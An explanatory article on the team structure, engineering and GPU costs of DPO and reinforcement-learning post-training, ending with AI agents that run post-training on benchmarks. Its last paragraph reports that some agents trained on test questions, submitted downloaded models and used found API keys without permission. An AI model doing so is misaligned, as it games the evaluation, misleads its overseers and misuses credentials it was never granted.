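
Evaluation also takes a lot of computing time. *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (2026), a study of how DPO's best settings change with model size, used about 11,800 GPU-hours on models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, with 29% of that time spent on evaluation.

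The preference stage also has to fit with stages that other people are changing. Geng and Lambert say that research papers study preference training on its own, whereas every part of the Olmo 3 pipeline was changing at once. A new SFT model can change which preference data and learning rate work best, so the preference group may have to repeat its search for both whenever the SFT group delivers one.

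Nvidia had a similar problem with Nemotron 3 Ultra, as Lambert recounts in a 2026 Interconnects conversation, *Frontier post-training recipe review with Finbarr Timbers*. Nvidia trained more than ten specialist models and used them to teach a general one. Because it developed the teachers and the student in parallel, some had learned from different SFT data and reasoned differently, which made the teaching less effective. Adding people lets a company develop more specialist models at once, but also makes them harder to keep compatible.

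### The reward model as a boundary between teams

With a separate reward model, one group can collect comparisons, retrain the model and test it on held-out pairs while another group works on the policy. When the new reward model is ready, the policy group can load it without rewriting the training loop. Lambert wrote in Interconnects in late 2023 that many conversations had convinced him that the leading laboratories worked this way.

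DPO has no separate scorer to hand over, so the only way to improve its implicit reward is to train the policy.

The boundary also helps when the form of feedback changes. Suppose a company starts training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from its product. With RLHF, it needs a new loss for the reward model but can train the policy as before. DPO's loss needs pairs of responses, so a company using DPO would have to switch to an algorithm such as Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), which learns from single responses marked good or bad. Lambert raised the same concern about using DPO with scores from running code or detecting toxic text, which a reinforcement learning system can use directly.

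In practice, the two groups can't work entirely separately. Experiments by Zheng and colleagues and by Ivison and colleagues showed that testing a reward model on its own is a poor way to predict how well a policy trained with it will perform. The reward model group therefore needs regular policy runs to find out whether its work has helped.

Online DPO with a separate reward model restores the boundary. With offline DPO, one group can still build the dataset while another maintains the trainer. The data group has to train a policy to test each version of the dataset, but this takes little compute for small models. *GAW-PO* (2026), a paper on weighting tokens in preference training, reports about 40 GPU-hours for one pass over 209,000 pairs with a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model. The boundary matters more when training a policy takes days or when several models share one reward model. Lambert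 raised the boundary's importance as a question and had no measurements to answer it.

### What headcounts show

The *Olmo 3* report names 67 contributors, 30 of them core, for the whole project, including pretraining, data and evaluation. The final training of the 32-billion-parameter Think model took about 56 days, with only nine of them spent on SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning combined. The number of people who worked on preference training must be much smaller than 67, but it can't be determined from the author list.

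CarperAI provides a more direct measure of team size. Lambert estimated that it had at least five full-time employees working on RLHF, across open and private projects. They used the immature tools of 2022 and 2023. A team of five is specialised but not large.

Comparing the models that large and small teams release is a poor way to measure what the extra people achieved, because a large company usually also has more GPUs and more data. Its product usually has to handle many languages, tools and safety problems too, so it may employ hundreds of people to meet its customers' needs, whichever loss function it uses.

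Team size also influences the choice of recipe. Lambert says in Interconnects that Olmo 3 was near the limit of what the institute could organise, and that much of modern post-training is "wrangling an org chart". The institute added reasoning to its existing sequence of SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning because it lacked the people for a more complicated process. A larger company can assign each specialist model to a different group. Timbers considers InstructGPT's original recipe simple enough for one small team.

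A simple recipe can be an advantage. Timbers has repeatedly seen recipes collapse because a team changed too much at once. He praised Microsoft's new post-training team for choosing a conservative recipe with three specialists and carrying it out well.

Antoine Buteau's *Lessons from Nathan Lambert* quotes Lambert as saying in August 2026 that researchers' skill, their alignment with one another and the organisation chart can multiply a model's output. This is his opinion rather than a measured result. If he is right, a well-organised team of ten could outperform a badly organised team of fifty.

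### Why DPO at scale also needs engineers

Olmo 3's DPO stage had the kind of problems people usually associate with reinforcement learning. Geng and Lambert report that the team had to make several changes to rescue one large run. They changed the settings of NCCL, Nvidia's library for moving data between GPUs, along with how DeepSpeed split the model and details of the forward pass.

None of these problems comes from the DPO formula, but the formula can be sensitive to numerical errors because it sums log-probabilities over every token. Suppose a fault shifts the policy's log-probabilities by 0.01 per token on a chosen response of 1,000 tokens. The total shifts by 10, so with $\beta=0.1$ the margin shifts by 1. The first loss would then be about 0.31 or 1.31, depending on the direction of the error, instead of 0.693. An engineer who knows the correct starting value can catch this fault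 before training continues, but still has to find its cause.

The cluster was unreliable too. According to *Olmo 3*, a full search over DPO learning rates for the 32-billion-parameter model should have taken about 18 hours, with 64 GPUs for each job, but instability stretched it over several days. The reinforcement learning runs that followed took about five days, and the team lost at least one of those days to similar problems.

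A smaller project shows how quickly DPO's computing needs can grow with model size. *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) describes DPO on an 8-billion-parameter model and on a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model that uses about 3 billion parameters per token. DPO on the smaller model needed four GPUs in one server and 14 GPU-hours. The larger model needed 32 GPUs across eight servers and 115 GPU-hours, over eight times as much GPU time for a fifth more training pairs. DPO on the larger model also used more GPU time than its SFT. DPO has to hold both the policy and the reference model in memory, including the experts that a given token doesn't use.

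The group ran both jobs with Nvidia's open NeMo-RL software, so it didn't have to write a distributed trainer. It still had to decide how to divide 128 experts among the GPUs.

### Open frameworks and hosted training

The same kind of software has made online training much easier to start. Frameworks such as verl already handle generation, scoring and weight transfers, which CarperAI had to connect itself. Improvements to these frameworks benefit everyone who uses them. The Olmo 3 team first took about 15 days to train its 7-billion-parameter Think model with reinforcement learning. After improving its software, the code for which is now public, the team repeated the run in six days with similar results.

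Some 2026 studies suggest what a small group can do. Zhang, Zhou and Cai's iterative DPO beat offline DPO after less than three hours of training. Stylianou and colleagues got more reliable answers from two small models by training them with GRPO than with offline DPO.

*Overlap, Unique and Conflict* (2026), a study of how well models compare texts, used both DPO and GRPO. Both trained only small add-on modules, which saves memory. Three passes of DPO took 32.6 hours on one GPU, and three passes of GRPO took about 80 hours on two to four GPUs.

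The table compares these runs with larger ones. Its cost figures use *Olmo 3*'s rate of $2 an hour for every GPU and exclude staff, data and failed runs.

| Training run | GPU-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, 8-billion-parameter CantoneseLLM | 14 | $28 |
| DPO with add-on modules, *Overlap, Unique and Conflict* | 33 | $65 |
| DPO, 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, *GAW-PO* | 40 | $80 |
| DPO, 30-billion-parameter CantoneseLLM | 115 | $230 |
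| GRPO with add-on modules, *Overlap, Unique and Conflict* | 160 to 320 | $320 to $640 |
| Reinforcement learning, 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think | about 10,400 | $21,000 |
| Further reinforcement learning, 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3.1 Think | about 113,000 | $226,000 |

In the one project that ran both methods, GRPO cost five to ten times as much as DPO, but a university group could still afford it. The last two runs cost far more, partly because the models reason at length and their responses average over 10,000 tokens. These runs also mix verifiable rewards with judged ones, so training on ordinary conversation would cost less than they did.

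A cheap run doesn't guarantee a good result, as the StatLLaMA developers found before they switched from GRPO to DPO.

Hosted services take over more of the work than open frameworks do. With Tinker, from Thinking Machines Lab, the customer supplies the data and training logic, and the provider runs the GPUs. Timbers told Lambert on Interconnects that this probably suits academic groups and new post-training companies better than renting a large cluster, which is very expensive when idle. A provider can keep its machines busy by sharing them among many customers.

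Lambert also pointed out that customers who train and serve a model on the same provider's system can avoid the mismatch between training and inference software that ruins some reinforcement learning runs. He said the coding company Cursor had used another provider, Fireworks, for its reinforcement learning, partly because Fireworks can transfer new weights quickly.

These services may not last. Timbers said that none of the many companies selling fine-tuning had really taken off, and he believed OpenAI had begun to close its reinforcement learning service, though he wasn't certain. Lambert was more optimistic about Tinker, which he said earns real money. A group using a hosted service avoids employing infrastructure engineers, but it may have to move its work if the service closes.

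### AI agents that run post-training

AI agents now write much of the code that engineers used to write, and they can run training experiments on their own. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gave each agent a base model, a target test, one GPU and ten hours. The four base models had between 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. The agents had internet access but no starter code or data, so they had to choose a method, find examples, train the model and fix whatever broke.

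In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 was training Gemma 3 4B to write Python functions. The first training job ran out of time after nearly six hours, so the agent cut the data from about 200,000 examples to 20,000 and tried again. It then found and downloaded a file whose absence had stopped the model from loading. Gemma's score rose from 0% to 37.3%. The agent cost $4.62, and the GPU cost up to about $30.

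*TrainExplorer* (November 2026) reported results on the same tests for Meta-Train, a framework in which an agent repeatedly proposes a change, trains the model and evaluates it. The overall column is a weighted average of seven tests. GPT-5-mini judged the creative writing.

| Who did the post-training | Overall | Calling software functions | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 7.5% | 1.5% | 1.3% |
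| Claude Opus 4.6, March 2026 | 23.2% | 75.9% | 7.8% |
| GLM-5.2 with Meta-Train, November 2026 | 32.9% | 70.8% | 33.3% |
| The models' own developers | 51.1% | 85.0% | 70.2% |

The best of these agents closed 36% of the gap between the base models and their developers' versions in March, and 58% by November. Part of the progress came from better software around the agent. GLM 5, the predecessor of GLM-5.2, scored only 13.9% in March with a general coding tool. The choice of agent still matters. *AutoTrainess* (2026), which presents another such framework, reports poor results with a smaller model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B.

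Agents have beaten professional teams on narrow goals. GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Gemma 3 4B to 89% on function calling, compared with 67% for Google's version. But Google was building a general assistant, while the agent only had to improve one score. Between March and November, agents improved most at creative writing, where quality depends on a judge's preferences, but they still reached less than half of the developers' score.

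Rank and colleagues also caught some agents cheating. Some trained on the test questions or submitted a finished model they had downloaded. Others found access keys to paid AI services and used them without permission to generate training data. The researchers used another language model to check for broken rules and gave each flagged run the untrained model's score. A small group that leaves post-training to agents needs fewer people to write code but still needs someone to check where the data and weights came from.
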